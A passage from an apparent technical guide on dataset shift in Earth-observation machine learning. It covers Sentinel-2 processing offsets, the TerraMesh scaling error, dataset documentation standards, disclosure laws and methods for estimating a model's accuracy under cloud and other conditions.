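Sentinel-2 images come from several instruments. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps, shows artefacts in pairs of images of the same area taken by different Sentinel-2 satellites from different orbits, in one case on the same day. Users whose task depends on small differences in brightness may therefore need to know which satellite took each image and from which orbit.

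### Whether pretraining on satellite images helps

These experiments used different models and scores, so their losses are hard to compare. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks and five types of shift, including changes of place, period, scale and sensor. Each task pairs an in-distribution dataset with a shifted one. The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data (15–20% on average, according to the abstract), whatever their size, design or training method. Some of the paired datasets come from different sources, and if those sources labelled their images differently, concept shift could explain part of the loss.

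Doerksen and Kerner rank the models by effective robustness, because a model's score on shifted data depends partly on how good the model is in general. The idea comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a study of models for ordinary photographs. In its original form, one first plots many standard models' accuracy on shifted data against their in-distribution accuracy, and fits a curve β. A model's effective robustness ρ is the difference between its actual accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy the curve predicts:

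ρ = A(shifted) − β(A(in-distribution))

Suppose that standard models with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually get 60% on shifted data, and those with 90% usually get 72%. A model that scores 80% and then 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 90% and then 73% has only 1 point, but it is more accurate on shifted data and would normally be the better one to deploy. Effective robustness is more useful for finding training methods that reduce the damage from shift than for choosing a model.

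By this score, geospatial foundation models were about as robust as general vision models, and even as models trained only on the labelled data for each task. No model was best for every type of shift. When Doerksen and Kerner fine-tuned all of a model's weights, each of the top three came first for at least one type of shift, but none did so for more than two. *Beyond Accuracy* found much the same under simulated cloud. MMEarth-Bench also includes two versions of the DINOv3 model, one pretrained on web images and the other on satellite images, and the satellite version had little advantage.

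Pretraining on satellite images may still be worthwhile, since it can raise accuracy in general and reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with a new region. More training data may not be enough either. In the 2020 study of photographs, it was the only remedy with broad benefits on real shifts, but even a thousand times more data left most of the loss in accuracy in place. Methods that worked against artificial image damage gave little or no consistent improvement on real shifts, which is another reason for caution about training on images with artificially added clouds.

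### The 2022 change to Sentinel-2 files

A change in processing software can also cause a mismatch, even when the ground and the sensor stay the same. Sentinel-2 files store reflectance, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects, as a whole number. This number was the reflectance multiplied by 10,000 until 25 January 2022, when the European Space Agency introduced processing baseline 04.00, a version of its processing software that adds 1,000 to the result.

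A technical manager for Sentinel-2 gave the reason in a forum post, *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*. Over very dark surfaces, noise sometimes makes the measured value negative. The old software replaced such values with the lowest number it allowed, which lost information. Adding 1,000 leaves room to store them. To recover the reflectance, a user now has to apply an offset of −1,000:

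reflectance = (stored number + offset) / 10,000

Ignoring the offset causes the largest relative errors on dark surfaces. A dark surface such as water, with a reflectance of 0.03, is stored as 300 in an old file and 1,300 in a new one. The correct conversion for the new file is (1,300 − 1,000) / 10,000 = 0.03. A program that ignores the offset calculates 1,300 / 10,000 = 0.13, more than four times the true value. For snow with a reflectance of 0.80, the same mistake gives 0.90, which is only an eighth too high.

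Ratios between bands change as well. A common measure of vegetation, the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), is near-infrared minus red, divided by near-infrared plus red. For healthy plants with a red reflectance of 0.03 and a near-infrared reflectance of 0.40, NDVI is 0.37 / 0.43 = 0.86. If a program ignores the offset, the difference stays at 0.37 but the sum rises to 0.63, and NDVI falls to 0.59. One user on the forum was mapping bare ground with an NDVI threshold from earlier fieldwork. Without a correction, the map would have shown too much bare ground after January 2022.

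A stored value of 1,300 meant a reflectance of 0.13 in an old file and means 0.03 in a new one. The same input can therefore have a different correct label, so this is not purely a covariate shift in the stored values. Reweighting the training examples would not help, but subtracting 1,000 from the new values removes the mismatch, except for the few values that the old software cut off.

To do this, a user must know which files have the offset. The metadata list it under `Radiometric_Offset_List` in Level-1C files, which record reflectance at the top of the atmosphere, and under `BOA_ADD_OFFSET_VALUES_LIST` in Level-2A files, which record reflectance corrected for the atmosphere. The file name also includes the baseline version, such as "N0509" for 05.09. The image's date is less reliable, because older images that the agency has reprocessed with the new software also have the offset.

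The documentation also confused some users. Forum users asked whether the offset was the same for every band, and one had found no other source stating that it was. The same user noticed that the official formula lacked brackets, so as written it divides only the offset by 10,000 and turns a stored value of 1,300 into a reflectance of 1,299.9.

Other processing changes are harder to reverse. In *TerraMesh*, Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues (2025) tried to label recent Sentinel-2 images with two existing models, one for land cover and one for tree height. The models had been trained on images from 2019 and 2020. On newer images, they predicted snow in deserts and negative tree heights. Blumenstiel and colleagues compared the original training images with newly processed versions and found large differences in reflectance, which they thought might explain the errors. Adding a fixed offset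 or rescaling the values did not help. They also considered weather differences between years as an explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

### The TerraMesh case

Blumenstiel and colleagues built TerraMesh, a pretraining dataset of more than nine million samples, mostly from 2019 to 2023. It contains images from before and after the January 2022 change, so they had to put the two groups on one scale. Nils Lehmann (2026) reports in *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh* that the published data were not on one scale.

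Lehmann became suspicious because the error of a model he was training on TerraMesh rose and fell at regular intervals, and because the model did worse than he expected on another Sentinel-2 dataset. He plotted the pixel values and found many below zero, although the paper gave a range of 0 to 10,000. He then plotted the lowest value in each image against its date. These minimums clustered around zero before 24 January 2022 and went down to about −1,000 after it. Average values were also lower in the later images, by about 720 to 970 units depending on the band.

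TerraMesh stores the acquisition time of every image, which was enough to date the problem but not to explain it. An early version of the paper describes adding 1,000 to the images from before 2022, which would give a range of 1,000 to 11,000. Code in the supplement to *TerraMesh* is consistent with this, since it subtracts 1,000 before making colour pictures. The later version that Lehmann quotes describes subtracting 1,000 from the newer images instead. Either method would have put all the images on one scale, but the published data match neither.

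The values in the newer images are too low, so someone may have subtracted the offset twice, for example from images that a supplier had already corrected. If the team had forgotten to correct these images, the values would be about 1,000 too high. TerraMesh combines two earlier collections that obtained their Sentinel-2 images from different suppliers, so a double correction could easily happen. A record of each image's processing baseline and of every later correction would show whether it did.

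Lehmann also could not establish how much the error had affected TerraMind, a foundation model pretrained on TerraMesh. The dataset's loading script, ibm-esa-geospatial's *terramesh.py*, supplies one average and one spread per band, calculated across all years, for rescaling the bands. Lehmann assumed TerraMind's developers had used these figures and suggested the model might perform differently on images from before and after the change, but he did not test this. To correct the error, he proposed adding 1,000 to all the later images, limiting the values to between 0 and 10,000, and recalculating the averages and spreads.

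In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the correction on a smaller model that compresses and reconstructs satellite images, training it once on the original data and once on corrected data. The model trained on corrected data was worse at reconstructing optical images (37.6 against 42.8 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better) and slightly better at sharpening blurry ones (22.2 against 21.6). It was also worse at reconstructing radar images, which the correction had not changed, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training. They concluded that the correction made no statistically significant difference.

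The error may have done little harm here because the model trained on both kinds of image and could learn to handle both. The jump was also modest, at a little under half of a typical band's spread. A model trained only on files from before 2022 has not been trained on the newer kind, so its user has more reason to check the offset before giving it new images.

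## What a record of training data contains, and what the law requires

### Which facts reveal which mismatch

The people who build a dataset usually know the facts that would reveal its mismatches, or could look them up. They know how much cloud they allowed, which countries they covered and which satellite took the images. A user needs seven kinds of fact in particular:

| Fact about the training data | Mismatch it can reveal |
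|---|---|
| Dates | A new season or year |
| Locations | New landscapes and new mixtures of classes |
| Sensor | Different bands, pixel sizes or noise |
| Processing version | The same reflectance stored as a different number |
| Exclusion rules | Conditions missing from the data, such as cloud |
| Class frequencies | Label shift |
| Labelling method | Concept shift, such as a different definition of forest |

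Dates and locations are most useful when recorded as the number of examples from each period and place. MLCommons' *GeoCroissant format Specification* (2026), which defines a format for describing satellite datasets, includes a sample entry for images of burned land that gives their location as a box from 24 to 49 degrees north and from 66 to 125 degrees west. The box covers the contiguous United States, parts of Canada and Mexico, and a good deal of ocean. A user cannot tell from it whether the images come mostly from California or from all over the country.

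A record of class frequencies should note whether the builders changed them, as in the wetland example. A description of the labelling method should include definitions of the labels. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), a standards body for geographic data, reviewed several mapping projects to find out what metadata they needed. A flood-mapping project in New South Wales needed, among other things, the definition of a flooded area. A relief agency that counts waterlogged fields as flooded needs to know whether the people who labelled the images did too.

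### Why exclusion rules matter most

Most of these facts leave some trace in the files. A user can often read the dates and count the labels, but the images that the builders threw away are gone. Write s = 1 for an item that the builders kept. The kept items then follow the distribution

P(x,y | s=1) = P(s=1 | x,y) P(x,y) / P(s=1)

The left side is what the user can see. On the right, P(x,y) describes everything the builders could have chosen from, and P(s=1 | x,y) is their exclusion rule. Different combinations of the two can produce the same left side. For example, a set of cloud-free images of the Sahara may be a fair sample of its weather or the result of a strict filter. If it is a fair sample, someone mapping the Sahara need not worry about cloud.

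A filter's effect on the mix of places is just as hard to see. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 images each of a dry region and a wet one, and 60% of the dry region's images are clear but only 6% of the wet region's. A filter for clear images keeps 600 and 60, so the dry region makes up half of the archive but 91% of the dataset. A user who sees only the dataset might think the builders were more interested in dry places.

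Sometimes the kept images show signs of a filtering rule. If every image has a cloud percentage and none is above 1%, the sharp cutoff suggests a filter. This works only for properties that somebody measured and included in the metadata. Builders may also apply the rule before they download anything. As the University of Twente explains, image catalogues let people search for images below a chosen cloud percentage. The builders then never download the rejected images, and unless they save the search settings, they may later be unable to say what they left out.

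A usable exclusion rule specifies the property, the threshold, and whether the builders applied it to a whole tile or a single patch. It should also include the number of rejected items. If the archive is public, the saved search settings are nearly as good as this count, because anyone can repeat the search without the limit on cloud cover and count the extra results.

### Datasheets, data cards and model cards

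Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a document that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Several of their questions for dataset creators are about what the dataset leaves out. They ask whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, what that set is, whether the sample represents it, and how the creators checked. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

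BigEarthNet's creators could answer in two sentences that they chose from Sentinel-2 images of ten European countries, and that the sample does not represent the weather there because they dropped tiles with 1% cloud or more. They could also write only "cloud-free images of Europe", which leaves out the countries and the cloud threshold. Gebru and colleagues don't ask about weather, but they expect each field to add its own questions.

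"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends writing datasheets by hand and reading the questions before collecting any data, while plans can still change. For example, a dataset builder who has to justify in writing a filter that removes cloudy images may find that it is unnecessary.

Data cards are more compact. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, describe a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset, which they developed at Google while helping 12 teams write 22 cards. They emphasise information that shapes a dataset but that nobody can infer from the data. Exclusion rules fit this description. People in their studies also wanted to know why information was missing, especially whether it was proprietary or unknown. Similarly, an empty cloud field may mean that the sky was clear, that nobody measured the cloud, or that the company chose not to disclose it.

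A model card describes a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with sections on intended use, training and evaluation data, and factors that affect performance, such as instruments and environment. They recommended breaking down results by these factors. For a land-cover model, that could mean reporting accuracy separately for several levels of cloud cover. They suggested that developers who could not describe their training data in full give at least its distribution over the relevant factors. This matters to users of ready-made models, who may never see documentation of the underlying dataset.

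### Croissant and its extensions

People usually write these documents in prose, which programs cannot easily search or compare. Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed for programs to read. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides the format into four layers: general information such as name and licence, the list of files, the structure of their contents, and details specific to machine learning, such as which items belong to the test split. Three large dataset repositories already used the format to describe more than 400,000 datasets. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires it for submissions to its dataset tracks.

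The core format helps software find and load a dataset, but it has little room for describing the conditions under which the data arose. Croissant-RAI, an extension for responsible AI, has more room for this. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) defines 20 properties for the extension, including collection, preprocessing, labelling, biases and known limitations. Nineteen of them hold free text and the other holds dates, so a program can find the entry on preprocessing, but someone still has to interpret it.

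One example is a real dataset of burned land in Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. According to its preprocessing entry, people filtered the images by hand for cloud and missing data "to provide as clean a scene as possible". The entry doesn't give a threshold or the number of rejected images. A user can tell that the builders avoided cloud, but not whether an image with 5% cloud would be typical of the training data or unlike anything in it.

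GeoCroissant, the satellite extension, adds fields for pixel size, the wavelengths of each band, sampling strategy and spatial bias. The last two are optional and again hold free text. MLCommons illustrates the sampling field with an entry that ends "cloudy scenes removed". The format does not define a field for the cloud percentage of each image. Builders can add a custom one, but two builders might choose different names and units, and a program comparing their datasets would not match the two fields.

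Software can write part of a record. Croissant Baker, which Al Attrach and colleagues built, scans a folder of files and produces a Croissant description of them. For a set of 12-band Sentinel-2 images, it correctly extracted details of each band, which some repositories' own generators had missed. A similar program could count dates or cloud percentages, but it could not recover an exclusion rule, because the rule is not in the files. Croissant Baker leaves this kind of information to its users, so Gebru and colleagues' argument for writing records by hand still applies to the part that matters most here.

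### Standards for satellite data

Satellite archives already hold much of the necessary information for each image. Many use the SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog (STAC), a family of specifications that OGC describes as having a small core and many optional extensions. STAC's *Electro-Optical* extension defines fields for the wavelengths of each band and the percentages of the image covered by cloud and by snow and ice. Other STAC fields record when the image was taken and which version of the software processed it.

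The cloud percentage refers to the whole scene, which can mislead someone who cuts scenes into patches. One per cent of a Sentinel-2 tile is 100 square kilometres, enough to cover 69 BigEarthNet patches completely. Providers can also link an image to masks of the pixels with cloud and cloud shadow, and a builder can use these to calculate the percentage of each in every patch. The shadow percentage is useful because shadow caused errors in the cloud experiments.

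OGC publishes the Training Data Markup Language for AI, and ISO's *Geographic information* (2025) is the international version. The standard has fields for the number of samples in each class, the classification scheme, the area covered and the processing history. Each sample can have its own date, area and history, and the labelling fields record who made the labels, when and how.

These fields would reveal most of the mismatches in the table above if builders filled them in, but few are mandatory. Of the 21 attributes that describe a dataset as a whole, only the identifier, name, description and licence are required. The standard has no field for clouds, although builders may add one. It has an optional list of samples deleted between one version of a dataset and the next, but this would not include images rejected before the first version, which is when builders usually filter out cloudy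 images.

### A sample record for the cloud example

A useful record needs both a prose description of the dataset and metadata for each image. The description can explain a rule and the reasons for it, but it applies to the dataset as a whole. The metadata let a user count how often a condition occurs, though only among the images that remain in the dataset.

"Low cloud cover" is too vague to act on. The phrase could accurately describe all the datasets discussed earlier, whose cloud limits ranged from 1% to 30%. It also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a tile or a patch, or whether the builders counted shadow.

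Here is a more useful record, for an invented dataset:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 6,000 patches, each 1.2 km across, with one land-cover label each |
| Dates and places | January and July 2021, Portugal and Finland; exact date and coordinates listed for each patch |
| Sensor | Sentinel-2A and 2B, 12 bands |
| Processing | Level-2A, baselines before 04.00, so no offset |
| Search | All 840 tiles in the archive for these places and months |
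| Exclusion rule | Rejected 660 tiles with 20% cloud or more, using the archive's figure for the whole tile |
| Sampling | Random patches from the remaining 180 tiles |
| Classes | Woodland 45%, cropland 25%, grassland 12%, five others 18%; no balancing |
| Labels | National land-cover maps from 2018, not checked against the images |
| Unknown | Amount of cloud shadow; whether clouds are thin or thick |

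The record also has a histogram, which gives the number of patches in each grade of cloud for each region and month:

| Region and month | Tiles rejected | 0–5% cloud | 5–20% | 20–60% | 60–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, January | 90 of 120 | 700 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Portugal, July | 30 of 120 | 2,850 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Finland, January | 300 of 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland, July | 240 of 300 | 1,600 | 220 | 130 | 50 |

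Someone who wants to map Finland in January can see that the dataset has no such images. Separate totals by month and by country would have hidden this, since the dataset has 1,000 patches from January and 2,000 from Finland. The column of rejected tiles shows that the archive does have images of Finland in January, so the user could download some and retrain the model.

For Portugal in January, the training data contains some cloudy images, but possibly too few. Suppose that half of the images in use will have more than 60% cloud. Only 50 of the 1,000 training patches for that month, or 5%, have that much. Correcting for covariate shift would give each of these patches a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the 50 patches would carry half of the total weight. Fifty patches are very few for eight classes, so the user should probably collect more.

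The histogram is enough to compare amounts of cloud. It doesn't cover shadow or cloud thickness, so the record lists both as unknown. With 12 months, 50 regions and ten grades of cloud, the histogram would have only 6,000 numbers, fewer than one band of a single patch.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Several laws require developers to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed, and it places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

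These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the law firm CMS, which attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

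Article 10 sets requirements for the data themselves. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed for them, must consider where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled them, and must identify relevant gaps. The datasets must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 is the most relevant to dataset shift. As far as the intended purpose requires, the data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will operate. A provider would struggle to meet this requirement by using a clear-sky dataset for a system meant for a cloudy region. Article 10 doesn't give customers a right to inspect the data.

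Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare. Item 2(d) includes, where relevant, datasheets that describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and the labelling and cleaning methods. A cloud limit is a selection method, so it belongs in the datasheet. Jain and colleagues name this documentation as one use for Croissant-RAI. The documentation is for national authorities and, for some systems, the independent bodies that assess those systems. Customers have no general right to see it.

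Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system in their work. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also include specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data.

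These instructions can cover operating conditions well. A sentence such as "accuracy drops by 20 points when cloud covers more than half of the image" would be more useful to many deployers than a full datasheet. But someone has to test the system on cloudy images before writing that sentence. The phrase "when appropriate" also leaves providers a good deal of discretion over the details of the data. Under Article 26, deployers who control the input data must themselves ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which is hard if they don't know which conditions the system can handle.

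Most land-cover maps probably fall outside the high-risk categories. A flood-mapping system might be high-risk if its purpose is to set priorities for sending out emergency services, a use listed in Annex III.

### Public summaries for general-purpose and generative models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, as CMS notes. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers list their main sources by type, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data, and give approximate amounts. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

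According to the Act's preamble, the public summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights, so it mainly covers the sources of the data. A reader could learn which websites contributed the most text, but very little about when the model is reliable.

The information more relevant to shift goes to fewer people. Under Annex XII, companies that build products on a general-purpose model must receive information on the type and provenance of the training data and on curation methods, including filtering. Annex XI requires a fuller account, which the EU's AI Office can request. Probably none of these duties apply to geospatial foundation models that only produce maps, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines focus on models that generate language, images or video.

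Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems available to Californians, including those released since the start of 2022. The summary must address 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information.

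Two of the items could help diagnose shift. Developers must give the period in which the data were collected and state whether, and for what purpose, they cleaned or modified the data. But the law asks only for a high-level summary, so "we removed low-quality documents" would probably be enough. A user could not tell from that description, or from "low cloud cover", what the model was never trained on.

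### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays much closer attention to operating conditions. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices include in their applications for approval a description of how they collected their data, including the criteria for including and excluding patients, and an explanation of how the data represent the people for whom the device is intended. For example, the FDA's reviewers would expect a manufacturer to tell them if it had dropped blurred scans, which is similar to filtering out cloudy images.

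The reviewers receive the full account, while doctors and other users receive the device's labelling. According to the FDA's draft guidance, the labelling should describe the device's required inputs, the data behind it, its performance and its known limitations. The FDA suggests a model card as one way to present this. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that leaves out the information may have to answer questions about it during the review.

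### The case against full disclosure

Competition is one of several reasons for developers to withhold parts of a record. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may accidentally reveal proprietary information and expose its publisher to legal risks. A company may have spent years working out which data to discard, and a precise list of its filters would save its rivals the effort. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets.

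Privacy can also limit how precisely a record gives locations, because exact coordinates can identify a farm and its farmer. Jain and colleagues note that people who compile crop-yield data often blur farm locations for this reason, and that this can make a model's predictions less accurate. If the record states how far off the locations may be, a user can at least allow for the error.

Too much transparency can also leave a system vulnerable to attackers, Pushkarna and colleagues warn. Suppose a government uses satellite images to detect illegal logging and publishes a record showing that its model had no cloudy training images. Loggers would learn from the record to work when it is cloudy. The government could learn from the same record that it needs a better model, so withholding it from the public makes sense only if the people responsible for the system can still read it.

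Partial disclosure meets many of these objections. A hospital or company can publish metadata while keeping the data private. Al Attrach and colleagues designed Croissant Baker partly for this purpose, and it runs without sending files to an outside service. A developer can also publish a short version of the record and give the full one to a regulator or to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points as a general range.

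Counts are often the best compromise for diagnosing shift. The cloud histogram contains no images, coordinates or supplier names, but it gives the user in Finland the information they need. A cell with a single patch might identify a farm. Statistical agencies often hide such cells, but doing so here would hide the rare conditions that users most need to know about. Publishing "1 to 9" instead of the exact number protects the farm and still distinguishes a rare condition from one that never occurs. If a developer withholds a field, marking it "withheld" instead of leaving it blank lets the user know that the information exists and whom to ask for it.

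## Comparing the record with the conditions of use

### A check before relying on the model

A user with a good record can look for mismatches before running the model at all. The check has three steps:

1. List the conditions of use: the places, months, weather, sensor, processing software and classes that the model will have to handle.
2. Look up each condition in the record and mark it as covered, rare, absent or unknown.
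3. Decide whether to use the model, and for which images.

A condition is covered if the data contain plenty of examples of it, rare if they contain only a few, and absent if they contain none. If the record has no information on a condition, it is unknown, and treating it as absent is safest until someone finds out whether the data include it.

Suppose that an agency wants to map soybean and maize around Assis, in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, using Sentinel-2 images from November to January. A company offers it a crop classifier with this invented record:

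| Condition of use | Entry in the record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state | 8,000 patches from all parts of the state | Covered |
| November to January | 160 of the 8,000 patches | Rare |
| Sentinel-2, 12 bands | The same | Covered |
| Current processing software | Baselines before 04.00 only | Absent |
| Mostly cloudy skies | Rejected all tiles with 1% cloud or more | Absent |
| Cloud shadow | No entry | Unknown |
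| Soybean and maize | 1,900 patches, labelled from field visits | Covered |

The agency can correct the software mismatch by subtracting the offset of 1,000. The shortage of images from November to January is more serious. Soybean and maize grow in those months, so the classifier has had few examples of the crops at the time of year when the agency wants to map them. The cloud limit probably caused the shortage, since these are also the cloudiest months.

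The agency should run the check on the test data as well as the training data, because the training data determine what the model could learn and the test data show the conditions under which its accuracy has been measured. A model can have a published score for cloudy images without having trained on any, as do the models in CloudyBigEarthNet that were trained on clear images.

### Finding out how cloudy the region is

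To fill in the weather row, the agency needs to know how often clouds cover Assis each month. Wilson and Jetz mapped cloud frequency from 15 years of twice-daily satellite images in *Remotely Sensed High-Resolution Global Cloud Dynamics for Predicting Ecosystem and Biodiversity Distributions* (2016). Their monthly maps cover nearly all the world's land in cells of about one square kilometre. Stricker and colleagues used these maps to choose realistic cloudy images.

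Annual averages of cloud cover are good enough in some regions and misleading in others. Tropical and subtropical rainforests are cloudy about 80% of the time, and their 12 monthly averages have a standard deviation of only about 6 percentage points. Over the monsoon regions of India, the standard deviation is about 30 points.

*Assessment of Suitable Observation Conditions* (Eberhardt, Mello and colleagues, 2014) gives monthly clear-sky percentages for four Brazilian states, calculated from 13 years of daily images. In Assis and other important farming areas of São Paulo, less than 20% of the sky was clear between November and January. A follow-up, *Cloud Cover Assessment for Operational Crop Monitoring Systems in Tropical Areas* (Eberhardt, Schultz and colleagues, 2016), used four-month periods. From November to February, clear sky averaged 15% in the two northern states, which include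 São Paulo, and about 45% in the south.

These clear-sky percentages may be too low. Both studies counted a pixel as clear only if NASA's cloud-detection software rated it clear with more than 99% confidence, so "probably clear" pixels counted as cloudy. The follow-up also used version 5 of the software, which Wilson and Jetz avoided because its cloud frequencies depend partly on the type of land below. The agency can reasonably plan for about 80% cloud, though the true figure may be lower.

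A user can also count cloudy images directly. *Cloud probability distribution of typical urban agglomerations in China* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a pixel's cloud probability as the number of Sentinel-2 images in which it is cloudy, divided by the number that cover it. Ling and colleagues averaged this over three years, but a user could include only the relevant months. The paper's results show that climate zones are a poor substitute for local figures. Cities in subtropical Yunnan had an average cloud probability of 32%, compared with 38% for cities in the temperate north-east.

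Errors in cloud detection carry over into such counts. Sudmanns, Tiede and colleagues found in *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability* (2019) that the cloud percentages supplied with Sentinel-2 images were systematically wrong over high ground without vegetation. Ling and colleagues report a cloud probability of 43% for the Tibetan Plateau, with much lower values over its lakes. They attribute the high figure to terrain and moisture, but the software may also have misclassified some bare ground as cloud. Buildings can cause similar errors. Imago's *Cloud probability statistics per small area in 2024* include a correction for reflective surfaces and misclassified building edges.

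All these figures describe how often a point on the ground is cloudy, while a classifier receives whole images. A figure of 80% could mean that 80% of the images are completely overcast and the rest are clear, or that every image is four-fifths covered. Real images lie between these extremes. In *SEN12MS-CR-TS* (2022), a dataset for training cloud-removal software, cloud cover ranges from none to complete, and its distribution has two peaks. Dividing images into clear and cloudy is therefore a tolerable approximation, but a histogram of cloud cover in local images would be better.

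### Estimating accuracy in use

Once the user knows how common each condition is, a weighted average gives the expected accuracy. Let q(c) be the share of images in use that fall under condition c, and A(c) the model's accuracy in that condition:

accuracy in use = Σ q(c) × A(c)

The sum runs over all the conditions, and the shares must add up to 1. Take an invented classifier that is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of cloudy ones. On a benchmark with 1% cloudy images, it scores

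0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.896

In a region where 65% of the images are cloudy, its expected accuracy is

0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.64

The benchmark score is almost the same as the clear-sky accuracy, so it does not reflect the drop in accuracy on cloudy images. In Assis, where 80% of the images are cloudy, the same classifier would be right 58% of the time.

The formula also shows how uncertain the overall accuracy is when a condition is absent from the test data. If nobody has measured the accuracy on cloudy images, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy in the region with 65% cloudy images could be anything from 0.315 to 0.965.

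The estimate assumes that accuracy within each condition is the same in use as in the test. This can fail if "cloudy" covers several situations. Suppose half the cloudy test images had thin cloud, on which the classifier is right 70% of the time, and half had thick cloud, on which it is right 30% of the time, giving the 50% used above. If nine-tenths of the cloudy images in use have thick cloud, accuracy on cloudy images is only 34%, and overall accuracy falls from 0.64 to 0.54. Splitting the images into more conditions makes the assumption more likely to hold but leaves fewer test images in each, so the accuracies become less certain.

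The formula works for accuracy because accuracy is an average over images. It does not work for average precision, the score Stricker and colleagues used, which depends on how the model ranks all the images together. Suppose a model that detects forest is given two clear images and scores the one with forest 0.9 and the one without 0.8. It then scores a cloudy image with forest 0.4 and a cloudy image without forest 0.3. Both pairs are ranked perfectly, so average precision is 1 for each, and a weighted average of the two is also 1. When the four images are ranked together, the clear image without forest comes ahead of the cloudy image with forest, and average precision falls to 0.83. To estimate average precision in use, a user has to put together a test set with the right mix of images and calculate the score on that.

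### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, applies the same idea to individual images. With p for the available data and q for the images in use, the weight of an image x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In the invented benchmark, a cloudy image gets a weight of 0.65 / 0.01 = 65 and a clear one gets 0.35 / 0.99 = 0.354. The weighted accuracy is again 0.64. Training with these weights would count an error on a cloudy image 184 times as much as an error on a clear one.

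Nobody can write down the probability of an entire satellite image, so people estimate the weights. One way is to use the cloud shares in a record. Weights based only on these shares correct only for differences in cloud cover, and they rely on the assumption that cloudy images are otherwise alike in both places.

Large weights make an estimate imprecise, because a few images then determine most of the result. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted images that would give roughly the same precision:

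effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

With 10,000 test images, 100 of them cloudy, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 423,700. The effective sample size is 100,000,000 / 423,700, or about 236. The 10,000 images therefore give about as much information on accuracy in the cloudy region as 236 images drawn at random from it would. The estimate of 0.64 has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If 10% of the test images had been cloudy instead of 1%, the effective sample size would have been about 2,300.

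The method fails if the test set has no cloudy images, and the effective sample size does not reveal the failure. Every image is clear, so all the weights are equal and the formula returns 10,000, the highest possible value. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 then reports an accuracy of 0.90, which is the accuracy on clear images alone. A user therefore has to check for conditions missing from the test set before calculating weights.

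### The area of applicability

Conditions such as clear and cloudy are easy to list, but many environmental maps depend on a dozen or more continuous variables, such as temperature and rainfall. A new place can have an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary. For these maps, *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) presents a method for finding a model's area of applicability, the area where its measured error can be expected to hold on average.

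One example is a world map of soil nematodes, a kind of worm. The map includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data has no samples from either. Its makers left out Antarctica, where the model obviously did not apply, but less obvious gaps are hard to find by judgement alone.

The method relies on cross-validation, in which an engineer divides the training data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each fold. It then proceeds as follows:

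1. Put all the variables on a common scale by subtracting the training mean from each and dividing by the training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance to the model, for example by how much the error grows when someone shuffles that variable's values.
3. For a new place, find the distance to the most similar training example. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated with the weighted variables.
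4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index. If the nearest example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07.
5. Calculate the same index for every training example, but measure only to examples in other folds.
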